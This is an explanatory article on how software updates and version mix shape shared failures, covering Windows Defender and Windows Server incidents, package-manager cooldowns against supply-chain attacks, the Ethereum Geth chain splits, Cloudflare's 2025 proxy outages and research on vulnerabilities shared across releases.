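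On Friday 13 January 2023, program shortcuts vanished from users' Start menus and taskbars. The programs were still on the disk, but many people could no longer open them in the usual way. The problem began at 08:51 UTC, according to an incident notice from the service provider AppRiver. Defender has an optional rule that stops macros (small programs inside Office documents) from calling certain Windows functions. A security intelligence update made the rule match harmless files, mostly shortcuts, and Defender deleted them.

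Microsoft confirmed the fault in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) and listed four bad security intelligence builds, from 1.381.2134.0 to 1.381.2163.0. The next build, 1.381.2164.0, stopped the deletions but did not restore the lost shortcuts. Microsoft wrote a script to recreate them, which had reached version 5.0 by 23 January.

The version of Windows made little difference. *ASRmageddon*, a post on the technology blog BornCity, listed Windows 10 20H2 through 22H2 and Windows 11 21H2 and 22H2 as affected, which covers about two years of releases. A company that had deferred every feature and quality update for the maximum time could still lose its shortcuts that morning.

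The companies that escaped had not installed any of the four builds, or did not have the rule in block mode. In audit mode, for example, the rule records what it would have blocked and leaves the files alone. Some large customers distribute security intelligence to their own machines and could have held back the bad builds. For the rest, exposure depended on how they had configured the rule, so variety in settings protected some companies when variety in Windows versions could not.

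Microsoft released Windows Server 2025 on 1 November 2024 as an optional upgrade for machines running Server 2019 and Server 2022. Within days, some of those servers installed it automatically, although the companies running them had not asked for it. ITPro's *Microsoft admits users received unexpected upgrades to Windows Server 2025* describes a Reddit post in which an employee of a small British business said the firm was not ready for the change and would not have the required licences.

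Microsoft opened an incident on 9 November and confirmed that some devices had upgraded automatically at companies that used other vendors' products to manage updates. Microsoft had labelled the upgrade as optional, and said that patch management tools must treat it as optional, not recommended. The upgrade shared its reference number, KB5044284, with a Windows 11 update. Techzine reported that certain patch management systems had misclassified the update, and that a customer of the Danish company Heimdal Security was among the first to raise the alarm. The shared number probably made the mistake easier, although Microsoft did not give it as the cause.

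The 365-day deferral did not help here, because Microsoft's feature-update policies do not apply to Windows Server. The administrators had left the timing to a patch management tool, and customers of the same tool could all be exposed to the same misreading, whatever dates they would have chosen. Microsoft temporarily withdrew the offer from the Windows Update settings page. It said that once the offer returned, administrators could control it by setting the target version to "hold".

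### End of support closes the window

A company can stay on an old version of Windows for years, but Microsoft eventually stops fixing it. Support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025. Version 22H2 was the last, so administrators could not keep support by moving to a newer version of Windows 10. The choices were to install Windows 11, which many older computers could not run, to pay for extended security updates, or to carry on without fixes. Businesses could buy the extended updates for up to three years, at a price per machine that doubled each year.

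StatCounter, which measures visits to websites, still counted Windows 10 on roughly two-fifths of Windows desktop computers in October 2025, when ordinary support ended. Such figures show which main version people run, but not how quickly they install the monthly updates. Windows 10 machines on extended support remained exposed to new faults as well as old ones. Microsoft listed Windows 10 22H2 among the systems affected by the cloud-storage fault of January 2026.

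An end-of-support date works against staggering because the most cautious organisations, which wait longest to upgrade, all face the same deadline. Those that postponed the move to Windows 11 for as long as they could had to buy equipment, test programs and switch in the same few months. Microsoft reduces this effect somewhat by giving editions different dates. Updates for Windows 11 24H2 ended on 13 October 2026 for the Home and Pro editions, but continue until 12 October 2027 for Enterprise and Education. The next deadlines are in January 2027, when support ends for Windows Server 2016 and the long-term release LTSC 2021, according to WindowsForum's *November 2026 Windows Update Roundup* (2026).

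### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, will soon regulate the default setting. It sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, although manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026.

Annex I of the Act requires manufacturers to make it possible to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. Where applicable, these must install automatically by default, within an appropriate time. Users must have a clear and easy way to opt out, receive notice of available updates, and be able to postpone them temporarily. The Act sets no maximum length for a postponement, so Microsoft's 30-day deferral and 35-day pause look compatible with it.

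When updates install automatically by default, a larger share of copies update soon after release, so a bad update can hit more of them. The recitals, which explain how to read the Act, make an exception for products whose users would not reasonably expect automatic updates, such as those for professional networks, and especially for industrial sites where an update could interrupt operations. These are some of the places where simultaneous failure would do the most harm, and the exception leaves room to stagger updates there.

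The Act also requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new functions where this is technically feasible. That could have helped with the September 2026 Windows update, which switched on a feature called Machine Identity Isolation. Some company computers had been set up for the feature without the server software it needs, and they could no longer establish a trusted connection to their network, which could prevent users from signing in. If Microsoft had supplied the security fixes separately, administrators could have installed them at once and postponed the new feature.

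Another provision could reduce the variety of versions in use. Article 13 allows a manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version of its software to fix vulnerabilities only in the latest version, provided that users of earlier versions can move to it free of charge and without extra costs for adapting their hardware and software. If a manufacturer did this, its customers could still postpone the new version, but they would get no security fixes until they installed it.

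## Waiting periods for new software packages

Programmers build most applications partly from *packages*, which are code that other people have published. A *registry*, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, makes each new version available worldwide within seconds, without prior approval. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can therefore publish a malicious version under a trusted name. In 2025 and 2026, many of the programs that install packages added a setting to ignore any version less than a set number of days old, similar to a Windows deferral.

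### How a lockfile pins a project

A project lists the packages it needs, its *dependencies*, in a file, usually with a range of acceptable versions for each. In a JavaScript example from Datadog Security Labs, `^1.0.0` allows any compatible later release of version 1, while `3.2.2` allows only that release.

A *package manager* reads the list, normally picks the newest version in each range and installs it. It does the same for *indirect dependencies*, the packages that the listed packages need. It then records every exact version in a *lockfile*. Later installations use those versions, even if newer ones have come out. The lockfile therefore pins every package, including ones the programmer may never have heard of.

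Without a lockfile, a project can start running different code even though nobody has edited it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by researchers at SafeDep in which a harmless Python script named a dependency but no version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious version did not exist yet. Once the attacker published that version, the next run of the script installed it. Pinning the dependency would have prevented this with almost no effort.

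The pin lasts until somebody changes it. A release that is only minutes old can enter the lockfile when someone adds a package, runs an update command, or accepts a newer version proposed by a bot such as GitHub's Dependabot.

### What a minimum release age changes

A *minimum release age*, or cooldown, makes a package manager install the newest version that is at least a set age. ekse (2026), in *Dependency cooldowns in rust*, tried a 25-day wait in Cargo, Rust's package manager. Cargo installed version 0.16.4 of the console package because 0.16.6 was only 24 days old. It also chose an older version of an indirect dependency whose latest release was 28 hours old. When ekse requested console 0.16.6 by number, Cargo stopped with an error that explained how to override the wait. After the override, the newer version was in the lockfile and Cargo installed it without an error.

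The setting determines only the minimum time a project lags behind new releases. Windows offers an update as soon as the deferral ends, but a project with a lockfile keeps its old versions until somebody updates the lockfile, which may be months later.

Most releases that a waiting period delays are harmless. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, imposed a seven-day wait on npm and PyPI packages at one company and counted 71 refused downloads in the first twelve days. The ones Jurković looked at were all normal releases. Ordinary bug fixes have to wait too, but several tools exempt security fixes. Dependabot, for example, proposes them immediately.

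The package manager also needs a publication date that an attacker can't falsify. Composer, which installs PHP packages, added its waiting period one version after its other security rules because publishers controlled the date in the package data, according to *Composer 2.11 Cooldown Policy* (Shocm, 2026). An attacker could have backdated a malicious release to avoid the wait. PyPI used to let maintainers add files to old releases, so someone with a stolen publishing token could have put malicious code in a version that users already trusted. In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, SC Media reported in *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). Nobody had confirmed an attack on PyPI that used this method.

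### Which tools have the setting

The table shows when the main package managers first supported a rolling wait, such as "seven days before today". The dates come from Nesbitt's *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (2026), Willison and Shocm.

| Package manager | Language | Version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm | JavaScript | 10.16 | September 2025 |
| Yarn | JavaScript | 4.10.0 | September 2025 |
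| Bun | JavaScript | 1.3 | October 2025 |
| Deno | JavaScript | 2.6 | December 2025 |
| uv | Python | 0.9.17 | December 2025 |
| npm | JavaScript | 11.10.0 | February 2026 |
| pip | Python | 26.1 | April 2026 |
| Bundler | Ruby | 4.0.13 | June 2026 |
| Composer | PHP | 2.11 | October 2026 |

Poetry (Python) and Hex (Elixir) have also added the setting. Cargo's version arrives with Rust 1.100 and is opt-in, according to *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* (Gooding, 2026). Bundler's is also opt-in, as its maintainer explained in *Cool down before you install* (Shibata, 2026). Composer users have to choose a waiting period themselves.

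pnpm has had a one-day wait by default since version 11.0. This default is loose, because pnpm will still install a newer release if nothing in the range is old enough. In recent versions, a wait that the user sets explicitly is strict.

The update bots wait longer. Dependabot has waited three days by default since July 2026, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Renovate, another bot, has a recommended configuration with the same wait for npm packages. The security company Snyk delays its automatic upgrades by 21 days, and customers cannot change the delay. These waits apply only to updates the bots propose, so a developer who runs an update command by hand gets whatever the package manager allows.

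pnpm and Yarn measure the waiting period in minutes and Bundler measures it in days, so a developer who copied the number 7 from a Bundler configuration into pnpm's would set a wait of seven minutes instead of seven days.

### How long malicious releases stay available

William Woodruff argued for waiting periods in a November 2025 post, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, citing ten recent attacks. Eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week. A 14-day wait would have stopped all but one, according to a passage quoted by insanitybit (2025), a blogger who disagrees with Woodruff. The exception was evidently the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, which was discovered after five weeks.

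Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks on npm and PyPI between 2018 and 2026. Half were online for 3.1 hours or less, and the longest known time was 2.5 days. The removal times are exact for 17 releases and upper bounds for another 20, some of which may have been removed sooner.

Santos-Grueiro also took 4,229 malicious npm versions from GitHub's security advisory database, using the advisory date in place of the removal date. Advisories often appear after the registry has removed the release, so this larger set probably makes waiting look less effective than it is.

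The table shows how many of the attacks or releases in each set a strict wait would have outlasted. Under the lag rule, the wait would have avoided them.

| Wait | Woodruff's 10 attacks | 41 reconstructed releases | 4,229 npm versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | At most 8 | 36 (88%) | 76% |
| 3 days | At most 8 | 40 (98%) | 76% to 83% |
| 7 days | 8 (80%) | 40 (98%) | 83% |
| 14 days | 9 (90%) | 40 (98%) | 83% to 90% |

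Santos-Grueiro gives figures for waits of 1, 7 and 30 days. The figure of 40 releases in the three-day row follows from the longest known removal time, 2.5 days, and the ranges in the last column follow from the figures on either side. The table shows one reconstructed release that no wait avoids, but its removal time is unknown, so a wait might have avoided it too.

The first day of waiting gives most of the benefit. In the reconstructed attacks, a three-day wait does as well as a two-week one. But Santos-Grueiro included only attacks with stolen accounts or publishing tokens, where the real maintainer is likely to notice an unauthorised release. This excludes cases like xz, in which the attacker spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust. All three sets also leave out undiscovered attacks, some of which may have been online for years.

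### The Nx attack of August 2025

At 22:32 UTC on 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of packages from Nx, a JavaScript build tool, on npm. Someone alerted npm at 02:44 the next day, and npm removed them all within an hour, according to Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns*. The malicious versions were available for about four to five hours and stole passwords, access tokens and other secrets from thousands of developers in that time.

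The lockfile rules determine which installations were at risk during those hours, assuming that the project's version range allowed the malicious release:

| What happened during the window | Version installed |
|---|---|
| A build server installed from an existing lockfile | Old, safe version |
| A build server installed without a lockfile | Malicious version |
| A developer updated Nx, or added it to a new project | Malicious version |
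| A bot proposed the new version and a server tested the proposal | Malicious version on the test server, even if nobody accepted the proposal |
| Any of these, with a strict one-day wait for every installation | Old, safe version |

In August 2025, none of the JavaScript package managers in the earlier table had a rolling wait, although the bots did. A project that stayed on its lockfile until the next morning in Europe was safe without any special setting. Removing the bad version did not protect a developer who had installed it at 23:00, because the attacker could already have the secrets.

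Time zones mattered too. In Paris, the window opened at half past midnight and closed before six in the morning, but in Melbourne it opened at 08:32, as people were starting work. Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* describes the same bad timing for Melbourne developers in March 2026, when an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a popular package for sending web requests.

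A setting also protects users only if the installed tool supports it. After a later compromise of the Nx Console tool, its developers reported that an old version of pnpm had ignored the minimum release age setting, as Nesbitt (2026) noted in *Package Manager Trends*. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error at any setting they don't recognise.

### The free-rider objection

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that waiting works only because other people install first. "I don't want my security to depend on someone else getting hacked first," Paterson writes. People who have not configured a wait become unpaid testers. If a release is malicious, they get hacked, the registry removes the release, and the people who waited never install it.

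If everyone waited the same seven days, there would be no testers, and an attack that only victims could detect would start a week later.

Many projects choose the same wait. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted its waiting period by the end of April 2026. Of the general delays these projects set, 64.3% were seven days. Warnings from security-checking tools prompted many of the adoptions. One such tool, zizmor, flags any wait shorter than seven days by default, which may help explain why seven days is so common.

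Paterson would rather have the registry hold every new release in an *upload queue* for a few days. Scanners could inspect it there, volunteers could try it, and the maintainers would get a notice that might alert them to a release they had not made. Debian, a version of Linux, does something similar, normally keeping a new package in its "unstable" collection for 2 to 10 days before moving it to "testing". A queue would protect people who had never heard of the setting. But everyone would also get the release at the same time, so there would still be no early adopters apart from the volunteers.

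Scott Takes prefers phased rollouts, in which a small group would still get each release first. Choosing that group at random would keep the risk from always falling on the same careless or unlucky projects. Some projects in the group would still get hacked unless scanners had a few days to check the release first.

Waiting also protects other developers, a benefit that the free-rider objection leaves out. Some attacks spread like worms, using secrets stolen from one developer to publish malicious versions of that developer's packages. A developer who avoids infection by waiting cannot pass it on.

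### Who finds the bad releases

The usual reply to Paterson is that people other than the victims can find bad releases. Security companies scan new packages as they appear, and a maintainer may notice a release that nobody on the project made. In an online discussion of *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, one reader argued that the wait is meant to give maintainers time to raise the alarm, regardless of who installs first. If that is right, waiting would benefit everyone even if everyone did it.

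The axios attack supports this. A scanner run by the security company Socket flagged the malicious release about six minutes after publication, according to Heffner, but the release stayed online for about three hours. Most of the danger came from the delay before npm removed it. Even if every project had been waiting a day to install new releases, the scanner could have found it just as quickly, with no victims.

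The Nx attack is less reassuring because npm was alerted more than four hours after the packages were published, and thousands of developers had secrets stolen before the packages were removed. If scanners flagged the packages within minutes, the warning took hours to reach npm. The timing fits at least as well with users having discovered the attack.

Santos-Grueiro's removal times show when a release disappeared, but not whether scanners or users noticed it. One would expect a median of 3.1 hours if scanners work well, but also if thousands of people install a popular package every hour and some of them notice something odd. Heffner cites a finding by another security company, StepSecurity, that most malicious releases come to light within 24 hours, but that doesn't show who discovers them either.

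insanitybit makes a related point about all such figures: they come from a world in which most people update quickly. The 41 reconstructed releases all date from before Dependabot's default wait, and at the end of April 2026 fewer than one in ten of the projects in Tanaka and colleagues' study had set a wait of their own. If victims have been doing much of the detecting, malicious releases should stay online longer as more projects wait. The attacks since July 2026 would be the first place to look for this.

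Attackers could also adapt, insanitybit suggests, by publishing a malicious version and then reporting a security hole in the previous one, so that the malicious version looks like an urgent fix. Dependabot, Renovate and Hex all have ways to skip the wait when there is a security advisory, so the trick could work if a false or exaggerated report were accepted. Removing the exemption would be worse, because every genuine security fix would then have to wait too.

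On balance, the reply is fairly strong for crude attacks that use stolen credentials. Code that searches a disk for passwords and sends them to a stranger's server looks suspicious even if nobody runs it, and giving scanners one to three extra days to find it does little harm.

### Faults that appear only in use

A scanner has much less to find in an ordinary programming mistake, because nothing in it resembles an attack. A new version of a package might round prices incorrectly in one currency, or use a little more memory every hour until the server stops. The new version presumably passed the package's own tests before release, so the mistake is likely to surface only when somebody uses the package for real work.

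Suppose such a fault takes three days of use to notice. If some projects install the release immediately, their developers can report the fault on day three, and a project that waits seven days can avoid it. If every project waits seven days, the first reports come on day ten, and every project that has updated by then has the fault. The free-rider objection therefore applies almost fully to faults of this kind.

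Tanaka and colleagues cite research showing that updates sometimes break the programs that use them, even when their version numbers indicate that they are compatible. Renovate introduced its original waiting period in 2019 to protect projects from withdrawn packages, not from attackers. npm lets publishers withdraw a new package within 72 hours, and projects that had adopted one too quickly could stop building.

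xz shows that a deliberate attack can be just as hard to scan for. The person who discovered the backdoor was a user who noticed that remote logins had become slow. If everyone had waited 14 days before installing that version, and nothing but use could have revealed the problem, the discovery would probably have come after about seven weeks instead of five. GitHub has acknowledged that Dependabot's wait does little against long-planned backdoors, according to Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on software.

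Developers of pub, the package manager for the Dart language, have discussed a rule that would help with ordinary mistakes by skipping a version if a newer one followed soon after, on the theory that the second release probably fixed something in the first. But the maintainer usually learns of a mistake because somebody has installed the first version and complained.

For now, plenty of people still update early enough to warn others about a bad release. Dependabot only proposes updates, and Tanaka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which automatic tools accepted about 8% of its proposals. A person decides when to accept most of the others, and some people take weeks. Even projects with the same seven-day setting therefore adopt a release on different days.

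## When two software versions meet the same trigger: Ethereum, Cloudflare and OpenBSD

Waiting to update can backfire when a new release fixes an old fault, because the copies that have not updated are then the ones at risk. If the new release inherits the fault, old and new copies are both at risk, though they may fail in different ways. An event that reaches old and new copies at once shows which are exposed, as happened in Ethereum's two chain splits and in two outages at the internet company Cloudflare.

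### The Ethereum split of November 2020

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger of payments and small programs. Thousands of computers, called *nodes*, each keep a copy. New transactions arrive in batches called *blocks*, and each block builds on the one before. A node runs a program called a *client*, which carries out every transaction and compares a fingerprint of the result with the one in the block. If the two differ, the node rejects the block and everything built on it.

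Several teams independently write Ethereum clients from one specification. In August 2020, about 80% of nodes ran Geth and 18% ran OpenEthereum, according to *Finding Consensus Bugs in Ethereum via Multi-transaction Differential Fuzzing* (Yang, Kim and Chun).

Geth 1.9.7, released on 7 November 2019, had an error in a built-in copying function. The Ethereum Foundation's *Geth security release* (2020) explains how to expose it. A program stores a value X in memory, calls the copying function, overwrites the memory with Y and then reads what the function returned. The result should be X, but Geth returned Y because it had kept a reference to the memory instead of making a separate copy.

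Yang and colleagues found the error by feeding the same random transactions to Geth and OpenEthereum and comparing the results. They reported it on 15 July 2020, and five days later Geth's developers released a one-line fix in version 1.9.17 without announcing it. In *Geth v1.9.17 Post Mortem*, karalabe (2020) explained that node operators take weeks or months to update, so an announcement could have helped an attacker strike before they did.

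On 11 November 2020, a transaction in block 11,234,873 triggered the fault. CoinDesk reported that a representative of Optimism, a project that builds on Ethereum, said the project had sent it on purpose. Nodes running Geth 1.9.7 to 1.9.16 got a different result from newer Geth nodes and the other clients. The old nodes left the main chain and followed their own for about 30 blocks, which became worthless once the operators updated. Yang and colleagues put the value of transfers in the corresponding stretch of the main chain at about $8.6 million.

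The best-known service affected was Infura, which runs nodes for other companies' applications. The Block's *Ethereum's consensus bug chain split revives the specter of network centralization* (2020) cites one estimate from earlier that year that as many as 70% of Ethereum applications relied on it. The wallet MetaMask had disruptions, and the exchange Binance temporarily halted withdrawals. The failure of a service that counts as only a few nodes in a census can therefore affect many users.

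Infura had pinned parts of its system to older versions of Geth that it considered stable. Its incident log, *ETH1 Mainnet API service degradation* (2020), lists 1.9.9 and 1.9.13 among the versions that failed and reports that components on 1.9.19 or later kept working. The incident still lasted from 08:12 to 14:42 UTC. Corda's *An analysis of Ethereum's recent chain split* (2020) reports that customers' programs kept retrying failed requests, which overloaded other Infura services until the company had to switch those off too. Infura also used a modified copy of Geth, which made the emergency upgrade harder.

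Infura had a good reason to be behind on updates. It had decided to take its time over them after several bad experiences with bugs in new releases, according to CoinMarketCap's *Ethereum's Infura-iating Outage Revives Decentralization Concerns*. Companies use N-1 policies for the same reason. Blockchair, which runs a website for searching the ledger, skipped the update because it looked too minor to justify the downtime. Nobody had announced that this release mattered more than others.

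### The lag rule for a repaired fault

The lag rule needs one more term when the vendor has already released a repair. Suppose an event triggers a fault *a* days after the first faulty version came out and *b* days after the first repaired one. Copies with a lag of *b* days or less have the repair. Copies with a lag of more than *a* days still run a version from before the fault. The rest, a share *F*(*a*) − *F*(*b*) of the fleet, fail.

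In November 2020, a was 370 days and b was 114, so the operators in danger were those whose lag was more than 16 weeks but no more than about a year. The hypothetical fleet from the first section, in which the slowest operators wait 60 days, would have escaped. Some Geth operators took longer to update. karalabe wrote that "most nodes" had updated but gave no share, though other measurements show how slow blockchain operators can be. *Who Patches the Lightning Network* (2026) cites a study in which 68% of Geth nodes were two or more releases behind, and an estimate that about 40% of nodes running Parity, the client later renamed OpenEthereum, were still vulnerable a month after a security warning.

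The slow operators ran different versions, but this made no difference, since 1.9.9 and 1.9.13 both failed at the same block. For this fault, versions 1.9.7 to 1.9.16 would count as a single version in the variance formula.

Updating did not remove every shared fault either. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2020-26265 Detail* describes another error that could split the chain, present from Geth 1.9.4 until the developers fixed it in 1.9.20. A node running 1.9.19 therefore stayed on the main chain on 11 November, but this second error could still have split it off at another time.

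The next day, the Ethereum Foundation warned operators about an error in the standard library of Go, the programming language Geth is written in. The error, which automated testing had found in October, could have crashed every Geth node while it processed a block. The Foundation told operators to rebuild Geth with a repaired version of Go or to install Geth 1.9.24, which already included the repair. Two versions of Geth released a year apart could both have crashed, because both included the same library code.

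Infura finished moving its main-network systems to 1.9.24 on 13 November, according to its maintenance notice, *Emergency Security update to go-ethereum 1.9.24* (2020). The update was the right response to a known danger, but it left all of those systems on a one-day-old release, so they would have failed together if 1.9.24 had contained a new fault.

### The second split, in August 2021

Nine months later a related fault split the network again. This time Geth's developers announced in advance that a security release was coming, though they withheld the details. The two cases differed as follows:

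| | November 2020 | August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty Geth versions | 1.9.7 to 1.9.16 | 1.10.7 and earlier |
| Repair released | 20 July 2020, in 1.9.17 | 24 August 2021, in 1.10.8 |
| Announcement | None | 18 August, six days before the repair |
| Fault triggered | 11 November 2020 | 27 August 2021 |
| Time from repair to trigger | 114 days | 3 days |
| Nodes still on faulty versions | A minority; share unknown | About 73% of Geth nodes, or 54% of all nodes |

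The shares for 2021 come from The Block's *Bug impacting over 50% of Ethereum clients leads to fork*. CoinDesk's *Ethereum Faces Chain Split as Node Operators Fail to Update Geth Hotfix* (2021) gives a similar figure of about 30% of users on the new version. These figures are a rare measurement of the curve F in a real fleet. Three days after an urgent, publicly announced repair, F was between about 0.27 and 0.30.

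More than half the nodes failed, but Geth's *Minority split 2021-08-27 post mortem* (2021) calls the event a "minority split" because most *miners*, the operators who at that time competed to add blocks, had updated. The correct chain therefore stayed longer than the faulty one. Three large mining operations, Flexpool, BTC.com and Binance, were still on the old version. If a few more large miners had been as slow to update, the faulty chain could have become the longer one, even if the number of nodes on each side had not changed.

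The new fault involved the same copying function. Suppose a program's memory contains 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and the program copies the first four numbers one place to the right. Memory becomes 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, but the function should still return 0, 1, 2, 3. Geth returned 0, 0, 1, 2 because it copied the return data only after the move had overwritten the original. The fix makes that copy before the move. Operators who updated promptly in 2020 therefore avoided the earlier error but still had this one, much as Ariane 5 kept a software error from Ariane 4.

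Geth's developers checked three other clients, OpenEthereum, Nethermind and Besu, and none had the fault. Products derived from Geth did have it, because they shared the same code despite their different names and owners. The same attack hit Binance Smart Chain, a separate blockchain, about 12 minutes before it hit Ethereum.

The trigger came 114 days after the silent repair and three days after the announced one, which seems to favour silent repairs, but two incidents are weak evidence, particularly as the first seems to have been an experiment and the second an attack. The Geth team came to see its public announcement as "a dangerous decision". LeftAsExercise's *Reconstructing the August 27th attack on the Ethereum blockchain* (2021) points out that anyone can find what changed in an open-source program by comparing the old and new code, and an announcement shows attackers which release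 to examine.

When developers fix a bug silently, operators also can't judge how long to delay an update. Commenting on the 2020 post-mortem, a reader called dankrad argued that the developers couldn't tell people that old versions were fine, and perhaps good for diversity, while also slipping vital fixes into new ones. dankrad suggested marking a later release as critical, so that everyone would update without learning where the bug was. This seems a reasonable compromise, because it would have given Infura a reason to update months before the split, although it might also have prompted attackers to search the changes between releases for the bug.

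### When the copies have to agree

If a bad update crashes half of a company's computers, the other half can carry on working. But a ledger's nodes have to reach the same result, so two versions that disagree can do harm even when neither crashes. If the disagreement splits the ledger into two chains, someone could pay on the faulty chain, receive the goods and still have the money on the main chain.

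A fix can create such a disagreement. Before July 2020, all recent versions of Geth had the copying fault, so the danger was a split between Geth and the other clients. Version 1.9.17 agreed with the other clients but not with earlier Geth releases. In a gradual update like this, the nodes are most evenly divided about halfway through, when neither group is clearly the main network. A slower rollout would have prolonged the division.

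Another commenter, gmaxwell, described how Bitcoin's developers avoid this. They first release a version that does not pass on transactions that could trigger the fault. The network then adopts a rule forbidding such transactions, which protects nodes that have not updated. The developers disclose and correct the fault only after that. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, replied that on Ethereum one can't safely tell in advance whether a transaction will trigger a fault, because the outcome may depend on what other programs have done by then. This is a serious obstacle to copying Bitcoin's method, but not for every kind of fault.

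Each version of the node software for Zcash, another blockchain, shuts itself down about 16 weeks after release, according to daira, one of its developers. If Geth had followed the same rule, every faulty version would have stopped by 9 November 2020, two days before the transaction that caused the split. Operators who didn't upgrade in time would still have gone offline, but on a scheduled date. The rule also forces everyone on a given release to stop using it by the same date.

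Running independently written clients has protected Ethereum from shared failures better than running different releases of one client. Yang and colleagues knew of no case in which two clients had the same consensus bug. But they searched for bugs by looking for disagreements between clients, so they would have missed an error that both clients made in the same way.

### Cloudflare's two generations of proxy

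Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors, filtering out attacks on the way. In late 2025 it was moving customers from FL, the old version of its main traffic-handling program, or *proxy*, to a new version called FL2. Cloudflare decided when each customer moved, so the mix of versions did not reflect customers' choices.

Part of the proxy gives each request a *bot score*, an estimate of whether it comes from a person or an automated program. A machine-learning model calculates the score from about 60 traits listed in a *feature file*. Cloudflare replaces the file every few minutes to respond quickly to new kinds of bot. The file is a content channel, and both versions of the proxy read it.

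Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes how the file went wrong:

1. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on a database.
2. The query that builds the feature file began to return duplicate entries, because it could now see a second set of tables.
3. The file more than doubled in size and exceeded the limit of 200 features.
4. Cloudflare's systems copied the oversized file to machines across its whole network.
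5. FL2 did not handle the resulting error and returned error pages for requests that depended on the bot module. FL kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero.

A score of zero marked every visitor as a bot, so customers on FL who blocked bots by score turned real people away. Customers on FL who didn't use the score noticed nothing. The two versions failed at the same time from the same cause, but the damage differed, and the older version was clearly better for some customers.

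The failure was also confusing to diagnose. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so for a while each new file could be good or bad, depending on which part of the database had produced it. Traffic recovered and failed again every few minutes, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. The gradual update did not limit the failure to part of the network, because each bad file went to the whole network.

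The old proxy did help with the recovery. At 13:05 engineers switched two other Cloudflare services, a data store and a login service, to an earlier version of the proxy. That version had the problem too, but it did less harm there, and error rates fell. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. An old version kept ready can help even if it shares a fault, provided that it does less harm when it fails and someone can switch to it during the incident.

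On 5 December the old proxy failed instead of the new one. While working to protect customers from a newly disclosed hole in React, a popular tool for building websites, Cloudflare engineers turned off an internal testing tool through a configuration system that reached every server within seconds. They used an emergency switch that they had never applied to that type of rule before. The old proxy skipped the rule as intended, but then failed when it looked for the results the rule would have produced. Cloudflare (2025) wrote that this error "had existed undetected for many years".

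FL2 was written in a different programming language and did not have the error. The outage affected customers on the old proxy who used a standard set of Cloudflare's security rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, and their sites returned errors for about 25 minutes.

| Customer's proxy | 18 November 2025 | 5 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New (FL2) | Error pages for requests that needed the bot module | No effect |
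| Old (FL) | Real visitors blocked, if the customer blocked bots by score | Error pages, if the customer used the standard rules |

Running both FL and FL2 limited the damage in both Cloudflare outages. If Cloudflare had moved everyone to FL2 before November, the November outage would have been worse, but the December one would not have happened. If it had moved nobody, the November outage would have been milder and the December one worse. The benefit was clearer in December because only FL had the fault. But FL2 was a rewrite, so it probably shared less code with FL than two successive releases of an ordinary product share. The December outage therefore shows that running separately written programs can limit a failure, but it is weak evidence that running last month's release beside this month's would do the same.

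Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to growing numbers of customers, starting with those on free plans, but configuration changes skipped these stages. In *Code Orange* (2025), the company promised to add similar stages for configuration by the end of March 2026, with automatic reversal if a step went wrong. Customers on free plans still wouldn't choose whether to test changes before paying customers received them.

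### How many faults old and new versions share

To establish how often successive versions have the same fault, researchers have to trace many faults through many releases, because a few well-documented outages aren't enough. The classic study is *Milk or Wine* (2006), in which Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter examined OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. The title refers to whether software spoils or improves with age.

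Ozment and Schechter studied 15 OpenBSD releases over seven and a half years, starting with version 2.3 in 1998. They used the source code's history to determine when each of 140 reported vulnerabilities had entered the system. Of these, 62% were already present in version 2.3. These *foundational* vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, counted from the release of version 2.3. The rate at which they were reported fell slowly over time.

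OpenBSD comes out about twice a year, so a user who stayed two releases behind would lag by about a year. More than half of the foundational vulnerabilities remained in the code longer than that. An attacker who knew of one before the developers did could have used it against both the newest release and the one from a year earlier.

Neighbouring releases probably overlapped by more than 62%, because the study counted a vulnerability introduced in the third release as new even if the fourth and fifth releases also had it. On the other hand, researchers had years to search the oldest code and only months to search the newest, which raises the foundational share. The study also counted only security holes reported by 2005. Bugs that crash a machine after an update could have quite different ages, since users tend to notice them quickly.

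In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) looked for vulnerabilities shared among 11 operating systems, including OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and several versions of Windows. They used about 15 years of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. After they excluded vulnerabilities in bundled applications and those that an attacker could use only from the machine itself, more than half of the 55 possible pairs had at most one in common. Pairs from the same family, such as Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, shared many more.

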